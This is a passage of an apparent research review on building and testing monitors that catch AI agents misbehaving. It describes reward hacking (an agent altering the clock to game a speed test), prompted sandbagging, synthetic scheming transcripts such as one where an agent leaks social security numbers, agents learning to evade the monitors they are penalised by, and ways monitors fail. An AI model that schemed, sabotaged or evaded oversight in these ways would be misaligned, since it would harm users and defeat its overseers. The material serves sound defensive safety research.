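MALT also contains 1,505 runs in which METR told the agent to sandbag or behave in similar ways. These agents tend to mention their instructions. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task", then planned a subtle mistake in its decryption code. A monitor could learn to look for such remarks, which an agent misbehaving without instructions would have no reason to make. METR had another model change these passages to "I want to sabotage this task" without changing anything else. METR put the reasoning from all its runs through the same process so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which runs were bad. It checked a hundred runs and found no faulty edits.

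Editing the wording doesn't make the behaviour more natural. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that agents might manage subtler sabotage in some circumstances. All the prompted sandbagging comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the other models METR tried followed the instructions less often. A monitor trained on these runs might therefore learn to recognise how one model sabotages its work when told to, rather than sabotage in general.

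METR's best prompted monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking, which was natural, and 0.91 on sandbagging, which was mostly prompted. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The two sets contain different behaviours, so these results don't show that natural misbehaviour is easier to detect. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, while one that sandbags may leave none outside its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking but reduced the detection of sandbagging. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour, but METR found that prompting models to reward hack didn't work well. The natural set also has only 103 cases, so the 87% catch rate has a margin of error of about 6 points.

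Monitors also miss natural cases that look blatant to a person. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program instead changed the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the real time. The agent described the change as a "performance trick" in a comment above it. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR expects better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable monitors to reduce such failures.

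MALT also includes a small test of altered evidence, in which METR had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, in a mixture of languages, or full of digressions. The monitors did about as well as before, without any training on such text. This isn't surprising for reward hacking, since the rewriting left the code and commands intact.

### Two ways to write a training set

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors developed on synthetic transcripts work on more realistic ones. It defines scheming as pursuing misaligned goals while actively deceiving people about it. The monitors read the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs, but not the agent's reasoning, and give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. To choose and improve the monitors, the researchers used two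 programs, STRIDE and Gloom, to generate 2,000 transcripts, half of which contain scheming.

In STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an entire transcript at once, including the outputs of tools that never ran. The program gives it one of 77 settings, one of 376 user tasks and, for examples of misbehaviour, one of 73 hidden goals. Claude Sonnet 4 then rates the transcript's realism from 1 to 10, and Gemini rewrites it until it scores at least 7, usually within three or four rounds. In early versions, Claude identified the misbehaviour as unrealistic and Gemini removed it. The researchers fixed this by telling both models to ignore the misbehaviour when judging or improving realism.

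Gloom uses two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One plays an agent with a task and sometimes a secret goal, and the other plays the computer, making up plausible output for each command. In one transcript, the agent speeds up a financial company's slow database. Among the real improvements, it adds a job that sends customers' account and social security numbers to an outside address every 15 minutes, supposedly to help with optimisation. The median Gloom transcript is 21,800 tokens long, compared with 4,500 for STRIDE, and the scheming is more often spread over several steps.

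Both programs check each transcript with a model that is given the hidden goal and only has to confirm that the agent pursued it. Without being given the goal, the checking model would discard any scheme it failed to recognise. The monitor is often a similar model, so its training data would then lack the examples it most needs.

For the test, Storf and colleagues used 7,500 transcripts from ControlArena, a collection of isolated environments in which agents run real commands. There were 1,500 transcripts from each of five environments:

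- **BashBench** has command-line tasks. In one bad run, for example, the agent secretly downloads and runs a malicious script.
- **Infrastructure-as-Code** has agents configure cloud services, and a bad run might add a hidden administrator account.
- **RogueEval** lets the agent edit the code that runs or evaluates a model, where it might disable the logging used for oversight.
- **AgentDojo** gives the agent banking and office tools, which it might use to leak account details.
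- **SHADE-Arena** includes tasks such as managing email and calendars, and the agent might forward private messages.

The agents were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To produce runs with misbehaviour, the researchers gave the agent a secret side task and then deleted that instruction from the transcript. A program checked whether the agent had completed the side task, so the labels didn't come from another model. The agent hadn't completed it in about 49% of these runs, and the researchers discarded those because they couldn't reliably tell a failed attempt from an ignored instruction. The test therefore doesn't measure how well monitors catch failed attempts.

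### What the monitors learned

The main measure was partial AUROC, which covers only false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. If c(f) is the share of bad transcripts caught at false alarm rate f, then

partial AUROC = (1/0.2) ∫ c(f) df, with f running from 0 to 0.2.

This is the average catch rate over that range. A perfect monitor scores 1. Random guessing scores 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5, because its catch rate equals its false alarm rate.

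Storf and colleagues tried 45 monitors, pairing each of 15 prompts with each of three models. The monitor that did best on Gloom's synthetic transcripts scored 0.853 on ControlArena, and the one that did best on STRIDE's scored 0.866. Prompts that ranked higher on the synthetic data also tended to do better on ControlArena, although the median and best prompts on Gloom were too close to tell apart. The synthetic transcripts therefore contained useful information about scheming in working software.

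A monitor can score 0.866 and still perform poorly at the false alarm rates developers can tolerate. For example, a monitor that caught 40% of bad transcripts at false alarm rates below 2%, and 92% at higher rates, would score 0.868 even though it would miss most bad transcripts at a 1% false alarm rate.

The monitor's answer format made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial AUROC on the synthetic transcripts was about 0.27 when it answered only yes or no, and 0.905 when it gave a score from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no answer discards the monitor's uncertainty, so the developer can't raise the threshold to reduce false alarms.

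### Would more realistic transcripts have helped?

Two results suggest that a lack of realism in the synthetic training transcripts wasn't the main limit on the monitors' performance. Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 ControlArena transcripts kept out of the test set, which should have clearly improved performance if realism were the main limit. It scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), slightly worse than the monitors chosen with synthetic data. STRIDE and Gloom also led to similar scores despite producing very different transcripts.

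The evidence for this is weak, though. Tuning here meant choosing among prompts and models, then improving the result by hand once. That only requires a dataset that ranks the candidates roughly correctly, so the finer detail in realistic transcripts was unlikely to help. The 0.81 is also suspiciously low. If the 1,000 transcripts had been representative of the test set and the candidates had been the same, the search should have found a monitor about as good as the one chosen with STRIDE. But the transcripts covered only some of the five environments, and the manual changes may have made the prompt worse.

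ControlArena's misbehaviour is also induced, since its agents act under secret instructions. Natural scheming may differ from both these real runs and the invented transcripts the experiment compares them with. Some of the successful monitors noticed comments or variable names in which the agent mentioned making its behaviour "subtle", and an agent that schemes for its own reasons may be less likely to leave such remarks. The monitors had more trouble when an agent openly disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless or gave a plausible technical reason for it.

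### Overfitting and fine-tuning

Further work on the prompts had limited benefits. Storf and colleagues started with a one-sentence prompt, revised it by studying its errors on Gloom, and reached 0.895 on ControlArena, the highest score in the main experiments. But when they started with the best of the 15 prompts, manual and automated refinement left the score unchanged or lowered it, except for manual refinement on STRIDE.

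One reason is that a prompt affects every judgement the monitor makes. An instruction to be more suspicious of file deletions may help the monitor catch one more attack, but it raises the score of every harmless clean-up. The optimised prompts also picked up peculiarities of the synthetic data. One automatically written prompt lists 13 warning signs and has separate advice on content moderation and hiring, which have little to do with most of the test tasks.

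Storf and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on the 2,000 synthetic transcripts to test whether prompts were limiting performance. They couldn't fine-tune the models in their main experiments because the companies' fine-tuning services rejected training data about scheming. In the table, a higher partial AUROC is better.

| Environment | Kimi with a minimal prompt | Best of 15 prompts | Fine-tuned |
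|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

Across all the environments, choosing a better prompt raised the score by 0.19. Fine-tuning brought it to 0.907, which was within the margin of error of the best prompt's score. These scores aren't comparable with those in the main experiments because the pilot left out transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens, including 45% of those from SHADE-Arena. After tuning, scores differed much more between environments than between the two methods.

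Fine-tuning also led to a new kind of overfitting. The training labels were always 1 for harmless transcripts and 10 for scheming. At the highest learning rate, the model soon gave about 87% of the validation transcripts one of these two scores, which brought back the problem with yes-or-no answers. The researchers therefore chose a very low learning rate, and performance on the validation set peaked after only 640 examples. They describe the pilot as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, since they tried one model and only the simplest training methods. Training on graded scores might prevent the model from using only the two extremes.

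### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

Storf and colleagues' training and test transcripts differ in realism but share a broad definition of scheming. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor trained on one kind of misbehaviour can recognise another. The benchmark covers three categories and has 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same kind of request.

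The researchers took examples of safety and permission violations, such as harmful answers and insecure code, from existing datasets. For sycophancy and bias, they added a misleading hint to a question and kept only the cases in which a model answered correctly without the hint but gave the wrong answer it suggested when the hint was included. Specification gaming means appearing to succeed at a task while violating its purpose. To elicit it, the researchers gave models tasks with loopholes, without telling them to cheat, and kept the responses that two experts independently judged to be gaming.

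They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on up to 153,581 examples that were relatively easy to produce. Training on insecure code cut the miss rate on that category from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. It had apparently learned to recognise insecure code and treat other code as harmless.

Training on sycophantic answers had the opposite effect. The monitor missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it also flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. Flagging responses at random at those rates would miss only 7% to 36% of misbehaviour, so the monitor's low miss rate is not evidence that it had learned to recognise misbehaviour in general.

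Training on all the data lowered false alarms overall and improved the detection of safety violations. But the monitor missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming, up from 49% before any fine-tuning. Some of that increase could come from a higher threshold for flagging anything, and yes-or-no answers aren't enough to rule this out. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

This result is less encouraging than Storf and colleagues' pilot, but the two are compatible. The pilot used Kimi K2.6, a far more capable model, and fine-tuned it so lightly that it may have kept most of its general judgement. Its training data also covered many schemes in many settings. A small model trained heavily on a few categories can more easily replace its general judgement with narrow cues. The 153,581 examples didn't make up for the small number of categories, which suggests that a developer should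 cover more kinds of misbehaviour before producing more examples of the same kind.

### Probes and a few real examples

Probes have less general knowledge, but they can also transfer from synthetic to real text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. These probes detect risky situations rather than AI misbehaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about monitoring agents.

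GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations and then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. On outside datasets, most of them written by people, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. Some word associations remained. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

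The 0.91 score probably overstates how well the probes would work in use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's opinions, although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases, which a deployed probe would have to classify. Even on this cleaner data, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

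A small amount of real data helped considerably. Adding 32 labelled examples from the datasets used for testing improved the probes, and adding more made them better than the best prompted monitor, Llama-3.3-70B. Training on synthetic and real examples together worked better than training on real ones alone, even with 256 real examples. This is consistent with Shum and colleagues' finding that reward models for coding agents ranked attempts best after training on transcripts from two sources.

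But 32 examples, half of them positive, may be more than a developer has for a rare kind of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used 1 to 10 positive examples to train probes to detect either spam or dishonest answers that a model gave under pressure. Training on all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) worked better than training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For the five best probes, using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

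For the spam task, GPT-4o-mini also wrote new positive examples modelled on the real ones. Adding one synthetic example for each real one raised the five best probes' AUROC by 0.026, and their catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. This was roughly as useful as doubling the number of real examples. Performance fell when synthetic examples brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, probably because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the synthetic examples were also very similar to one another.

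Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and synthetic copying wasn't tested on the honesty task. The gains from extra negative examples also didn't clearly carry over to text-message spam, where the extra examples raised AUROC slightly but lowered the catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate. A developer with five confirmed cases of sabotage could reasonably add a few variations of each, but a hundred variations would still cover only five incidents.

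### When the watched model changes

A developer usually has to retrain a probe for each new version of the agent, because the probe depends on one model's activations. Synthetic transcripts make this convenient, because the developer can run the same labelled text through the new model and collect its activations. A monitor that reads text can still run without retraining, but its training examples may no longer resemble what the agent does.

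The change can be especially damaging if the agent has trained against the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models penalised whenever a probe or language-model judge flagged them still learned to reward hack, and adopted behaviour that specifically made the monitor less accurate. Synthetic examples from before that training wouldn't include the new evasions. The developer would need recent transcripts from the changed agent, labelled by something other than the monitor it has learned to evade. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen might be enough to adapt a probe to an ordinary change of subject or style, but they didn't test agents that had learned to avoid detection.

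## Does training on noise teach a model to overlook subtle misbehaviour?

Training on noise can make a model overlook small changes that matter. The effect is clear in image classifiers. In the closest experiment on text, language models already missed roughly half of the reversals of meaning, and training with random synonym swaps raised that share by about 5 to 11 percentage points. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a monitor that reads agents' transcripts. Training on pairs of examples that differ in one decisive detail can offset the harm, at least for details like those in the pairs.

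The worry is that a model trained on noise will give subtle misbehaviour the same verdict as ordinary work. The argument is that noise training rewards a model for keeping its verdict when the input changes a little, and subtle misbehaviour often differs only a little from ordinary work.

### One missing option

In a hypothetical transcript, a user asks an agent to preview a clean-up of old customer files. The agent runs the clean-up command with the option "--dry-run", which lists the files the command would delete without deleting them. A second transcript is identical except that the command lacks this option, so the agent deletes the files.

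Only some kinds of noise reward a monitor for ignoring this difference. Training on copies that misspell the option as "--dry-rnu" teaches the monitor to recognise it despite the typo, which is useful. Deleting random words is riskier because some copies of the harmless transcript lose the option and become identical to the harmful one, but keep the label "harmless".

Software security provides good support for the claim that misbehaviour is often a small change, since a single added check can repair a flaw. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared the numerical representations that code-reading models produce for flawed functions and their repaired versions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction, was typically between 0.97 and 0.99. But some misbehaviour is much larger. An agent that prepares a theft over 40 steps leaves more evidence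 than a missing option does, and a monitor that ignores a few small details may still detect the rest.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a model that learns to tolerate one kind of small change will tolerate others. It isn't obvious why learning to read misspelt commands would make a monitor disregard a missing option. Experiments on images and on code give conflicting results about whether tolerance spreads in this way.

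### Justified caution and learned blindness

A lower score for the harmful transcript can be correct. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a preview, and the agent includes the option in 980 runs and omits it in 20. A faulty logger then drops the option from 10% of the 980 logs that should show it. The monitor receives 118 logs without the option, but the agent omitted it in only 20 of those runs. If nothing else distinguishes these logs, the right score is about 17%, while a monitor trained on intact logs would give nearly 100%. The faulty logger has made a missing option less reliable evidence of misbehaviour, just as garbling did with warning signs, so it deserves less weight.

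The lower score is an error when the log shows that it is intact. For example, if the faulty logger always drops several neighbouring words along with the option, a complete line shows that the logger was working. A complete command without the option should then score near 100%. If noise training has lowered that score too, the monitor is failing to use evidence that is still in the log. Only this is a failure of training, and the developer has to change the training to fix it. Where the lower score reflects real doubt about the log, the developer can reduce the need for caution by repairing the logger.

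### How image classifiers became too tolerant

The strongest evidence of blindness comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. Let f(x) be a classifier's verdict on an input x, and let O(x) be the correct label, which in practice is the label that people give. Someone changes x into x*, and the size of the change is at most ε. The classifier can then make two kinds of error:

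- **Sensitivity error:** f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x). The classifier reacts to a change that doesn't matter.
- **Invariance error:** f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x). The classifier ignores a change that does matter.

Researchers usually try to prevent sensitivity errors by training a classifier to give the same verdict when an input changes by up to ε. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this can reward a classifier for ignoring changes that matter. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label never makes a sensitivity error. A more realistic classifier might turn every grey pixel black or white before reading a handwritten digit. It would ignore faint noise, but it would also miss any alteration that makes people read the digit differently and leaves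 the black-and-white version unchanged.

No choice of ε avoids both errors if the measure of size ignores meaning. Deleting "--dry-run" and the space before it changes 10 characters and reverses the correct verdict. Rewording the agent's message to the user might change 40 characters and alter nothing important. A monitor that tolerates every change of up to 40 characters must miss the deletion, while one that tolerates only changes of up to 9 may overreact to the rewording. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) proves that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with such a distance you could classify any new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

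Jacobsen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers was inconclusive. On one set of altered digits, nearly all the classifiers failed completely, including the ordinary one without robustness training. On another set, one robust classifier agreed with people slightly more often than the ordinary one (58% compared with 54%).

Tramèr and colleagues found a clearer difference. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. In one version, the alterations affected about 26 of the 784 pixels. When these alterations changed the digit that people saw, an ordinary classifier matched people's labels 80% of the time, while five robust classifiers matched them 27% to 58% of the time. In another version, every pixel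 could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ordinary classifier then matched people's labels 51% of the time and the robust ones 8% to 27%.

One classifier provably kept the correct original label for 87% of test digits under any change within the 0.4 limit. The proof was valid, but some changes within the limit turn one digit into another, which makes the original label wrong. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits (63% in the paper's detailed results) and 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand.

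The gap between 60% and 12% is mostly due to the alterations rather than the classifier. The automatic method's alterations changed people's labels for 37% of the images, and the researcher's changed them for 88%. A classifier that always kept its original verdict would therefore agree with people on about 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the researcher's.

The more change a classifier was trained to tolerate, the more invariance errors it made. Even classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 per pixel made more of these errors than an ordinary one. Training with a limit of 0.2 also made a classifier miss more alterations of 0.3 and above, even though protection against harmless noise largely disappears beyond the limit used in training.

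### Why ordinary tests don't reveal the blindness

Over-tolerant classifiers can still do well on normal test data. All the robust classifiers above scored 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model in which the correct label z is −1 or 1, and the classifier receives several numbers, two of which matter here. The first, x₁, always equals z/2. The second, x₂, is −1 or 1. It usually matches z in the curated data used for training and testing, but elsewhere it rarely predicts z better than chance.

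For example, x₂ might match z in 99% of curated cases and 50.5% of real ones. If noise can shift each number by up to 0.99, it can reverse the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂. Training the classifier to tolerate noise therefore favours x₂. The resulting classifier is 99% accurate on curated data, even with the worst possible noise, but barely better than chance on real data.

In the clean-up example, x₁ is whether the option is present, which is decisive but easily lost to noise. The agent's tone could be x₂. If the agents in synthetic transcripts talk about concealment whenever they cause harm, a monitor trained on heavy noise may learn to rely on that talk, because it appears in many places and noise usually leaves some of it intact. The monitor would then miss an agent that deletes the files without comment, and testing it on more synthetic transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem.

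This model also supports adding more variation in training, provided it affects the right features. If the developer makes x₂ random, the classifier has to rely on x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with digits by adding small rotations and shifts, which don't change what a digit is. Classifiers trained with both these variations and pixel noise agreed with people more often than those trained with pixel noise alone. But when the pixel noise was strong, even the classifiers trained with both did worse than one with no robustness training. For transcripts, the equivalent would be to vary the agent's tone independently of whether it deletes the files.

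### What carries over to text

The trade-off applies to any measure of distance, including the number of edited characters or the similarity of two texts' representations. A developer who penalises a monitor whenever an edit of a certain size changes its score will face it. The risk is much smaller with ordinary random noise. If each noisy copy of a 1,000-word transcript lacks one random word, only one copy in a thousand lacks the option.

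Monitors also start with more knowledge than digit classifiers. A large language model has probably learned what "--dry-run" means before anyone trains it as a monitor, and light fine-tuning on typos may leave that knowledge intact. A small probe or a heavily fine-tuned model has less protection against learning to overlook such details.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested the trade-off on text with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained some versions with a method called SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms and keeps the label. They then searched for a single word they could replace with its opposite without changing the model's verdict. In another task, BERT was still 97.6% confident that two questions were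 duplicates after the researchers replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them.

The table gives the results for the first task. A missed reversal means the search found an opposite that did not change the model's verdict, and a false reaction means synonyms changed the verdict.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Missed reversals | False reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
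| | Random synonyms | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| | Searched-for synonyms | 84.4% | 56.5% | 21.7% |
| | Synonyms and opposites | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% |
| | Random synonyms | 86.2% | 67.2% | 10.0% |
| | Searched-for synonyms | 87.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% |
| | Synonyms and opposites | 87.4% | 33.0% | 27.5% |

Training on random synonyms made both models miss more reversals, and BERT's accuracy on clean text showed almost no sign of it. Misses rose by a similar amount, 5 to 6 points, on the duplicate-question task. Still, most of the misses were present before any noise training, and some may not be real errors, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the right answer.

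Other results in the paper are less consistent. Training on synonyms chosen because they fooled the model hardly affected missed reversals in the first task. In the duplicate-question task, it reduced them by 9 points for BERT and increased them by 2 for RoBERTa. When the researchers reversed sentences by adding or removing "not", training on random synonyms did harm in the duplicate-question task but had no clear effect in the first. Chen and colleagues also tested a filter for toxic comments. Even without noise training, they could almost always add toxic words that the filter missed, so the test couldn't show whether noise training made it worse.

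Safety filters have shown a cruder failure, drifting towards calling everything safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, to give all rewordings of an answer the same score. When the target was the rewordings' average score, the verdicts became very consistent, partly because of this drift, and accuracy on a standard safety benchmark fell by about 1%.

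Averaging can cause this drift. If four versions of a harmful answer have safety scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, their average is 0.4, so training raises the three correct low scores because of one mistaken high one. Pinneri and Louizos also tried a target that stays close to the majority when there are outliers, which would be about 0.2 here. This still made the verdicts more consistent, and accuracy rose for five of the six models, including from 72.5% to 74.5% for the larger Llama Guard model. But neither consistency nor benchmark accuracy shows whether a filter notices a small harmful edit.

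Research on code suggests that tolerance may spread less easily than it did with digits. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six models that look for security flaws, using functions edited in 11 ways that don't affect security, such as renaming them or adding comments. Training on the edit used in the test restored about two-thirds of the performance lost to that edit, but training on a different edit usually made the loss larger. If training a detector to ignore comments doesn't teach it to ignore new names, that training may not teach it to ignore a missing security check either.

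Risse and Böhme didn't test that last step. They did give detectors pairs of flawed functions and their repaired versions, and average accuracy was 43%, which is worse than guessing. But these detectors hadn't been trained on the harmless edits, so something else must have caused their failure to tell flawed functions from repaired ones.

### Training on small changes that matter

One reply to the tolerance argument is to train on both versions of the clean-up transcript, each with its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues note that a model can fit its training data while ignoring every change up to size ε only if no two examples with different labels are that close. The digits in their training data met this condition, but a training set with both versions of the transcript doesn't, so a model can't fit it without telling the two versions apart.

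A small extension of the earlier paraphrase example shows the effect. There, a strong penalty for reacting to paraphrases halved the credit β that a reward model gave to a useful feature. Now add pairs that differ only in this feature and should score one point apart, with γ times the weight of the ordinary examples. The loss from the feature becomes

(1 + γ)(1 − β)² + αqβ²,

where α is the strength of the penalty and q is the share of paraphrases that destroy the feature. The loss is smallest when β = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ + αq). With α = 10 and q = 0.1, the credit is 0.5 without the pairs and 0.83 when γ = 4.

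Chen and colleagues trained models in this way, using a loss that pulls the internal representation of a sentence towards that of a version with synonyms and pushes it away from that of a version with an opposite. Missed reversals fell to about a third, with almost no change in clean accuracy (last row for each model in the table). However, the method protected less against synonyms than random synonym training did. The opposites in training and testing also came from the same dictionary, so the result gives little evidence about other ways of reversing a sentence.

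Training on both the flawed and repaired versions of a function may not be enough to teach a model to tell them apart. In *PatchCon*, Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) used 4,314 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from Linux. CodeBERT, trained on these functions one at a time, classified both functions correctly in only 4.9% of test pairs and labelled both as flawed in 87.5%. The PatchCon method, which adds a penalty when the representations of a flawed function and its repair are too similar, raised the share of pairs classified correctly to 32.6%. Without the flawed-and-repaired pairs, that share fell to 7.2%.

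PatchCon got both members right in 32.6% of pairs, a modest result given that random labels would do so in 25%. It also reversed the labels in 12% of pairs. Some of its advantage came from reading long functions in pieces, because the share of correct pairs fell to 15.5% when the researchers removed this feature. Ordinary examples also mattered, since the share fell to 14.4% without pairs of unrelated flawed and safe functions.

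*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of training for reward models in a method called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should decide which answer is better, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on these "causal" pairs with the usual comparison loss, which teaches it to notice the difference.

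Crome also needs "neutral" pairs, whose members should score the same. It makes them by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Since neither answers the new question, their differences in length and style shouldn't matter. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Unlike paraphrasing, the method doesn't risk accidentally changing the quality of an answer.

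Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, the method that adds responses written for other prompts. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of reward model | Training | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers | Standard | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| | RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
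| | Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Scores each answer | Standard | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| | RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| | Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Chat Hard is the most relevant part, because its answers differ subtly. Crome did better on it than standard training in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type. By contrast, the paraphrase penalty in *reWordBench* had lowered clean accuracy on Chat Hard. But RRM beat Crome on Chat Hard in three of the six combinations. In five of the six, Crome's largest advantage over RRM was on Safety, where it gained 6 to 12 points. With Gemma-2-9B comparing two answers, Crome was also more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text from *reWordBench*, although it hadn't trained on those alterations.

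The researchers then removed or replaced the neutral pairs. Causal pairs alone did worse than causal pairs combined with any type of neutral pair, including paraphrases. On clean text, the best neutral pairs came from attaching answers to unrelated questions. On altered text, the best came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Learning to ignore irrelevant changes therefore helped when the model also learned which changes mattered. The comparison didn't include neutral pairs alone, so it can't show how much they would blind the model to important changes without causal pairs.

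### A test for agent monitors

Studies of agent monitors have used closely matched transcripts, but have not trained the monitors on noise. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, gave three guard models pairs of transcripts that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made the same call unsafe in one of them. The guards' scores ranked the unsafe transcript higher no more often than chance. But a simple direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, so the activations encoded a difference that the scores did not reflect.

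Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called. With that edit, the internal signal fell to about chance, which shows that it wasn't just a reaction to edited text. A test of noise training needs the same control.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) shows what can go wrong without closely matched harmless cases. It trained a probe to separate 141 runs in which an agent took an unsafe action from a mixture of clean runs and runs in which the agent was attacked but acted safely. The probe flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent resisted the attack, so it had learned to detect attacks rather than unsafe behaviour. Retraining it only on attacked runs recovered some ability to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, though a simple classifier based on the visible words did about as well.

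A researcher could test the tolerance argument directly by writing 1,000 pairs of agent transcripts that differ in one decisive detail, such as a missing "--dry-run", a wrong recipient or a reversed firewall rule. *AURA-Eval* (2026) offers a way to produce such pairs. A language model makes the smallest change to a scenario that reverses whether the agent can complete its task safely, and three models check that the agent's steps are unchanged and that the new label is right. *ATBench* (2026), a fully human-checked benchmark of safe and unsafe agent transcripts, could supply more material.

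The researcher would then fine-tune four copies of the same monitor on different data:

- clean transcripts
- transcripts with noise that never touches the decisive detail
- transcripts with noise anywhere, and unchanged labels
- transcripts with noise anywhere, plus pairs that differ in one decisive detail

The main test would use intact pairs, including some kinds of detail that appear in none of the training data. For each monitor, the researcher would measure how often the harmful transcript scores higher than its harmless partner, and the miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate. If the clean-trained monitor ranked 80% of 1,000 pairs correctly, a 5-point fall would be nearly three times the standard error of the difference.

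If noise that spares the decisive detail still worsens the ranking of intact pairs, the monitor has learned to overlook harmful changes as well as harmless ones, as happened with digits. If the ranking worsens only with noise that can delete the detail, it is probably because some noisy copies have the wrong label, and the developer can protect the detail or correct the label. If the monitor lowers its scores only when a log is visibly damaged, its caution is justified. The researcher should also repeat the test with stronger noise, because mild noise might do no measurable harm.

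## What should an oversight model do when evidence is missing?

When part of a transcript is missing, a monitor should estimate how often runs with similar records turned out to be bad, and separately report what is missing. The developer can then let the run pass, stop the agent or ask a person to investigate. This works well when records go missing by accident. If the agent, or anyone else with something to hide, can influence what goes missing, past frequencies become a poor guide, and giving incomplete records low estimates rewards hiding evidence.

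### Three labels for a session that breaks off

Suppose the transcript of the firewall session cuts off just before the harmful command. Its training label could be "bad", based on the full run, "harmless", based on the remaining text, or "cannot tell", because the evidence is incomplete.

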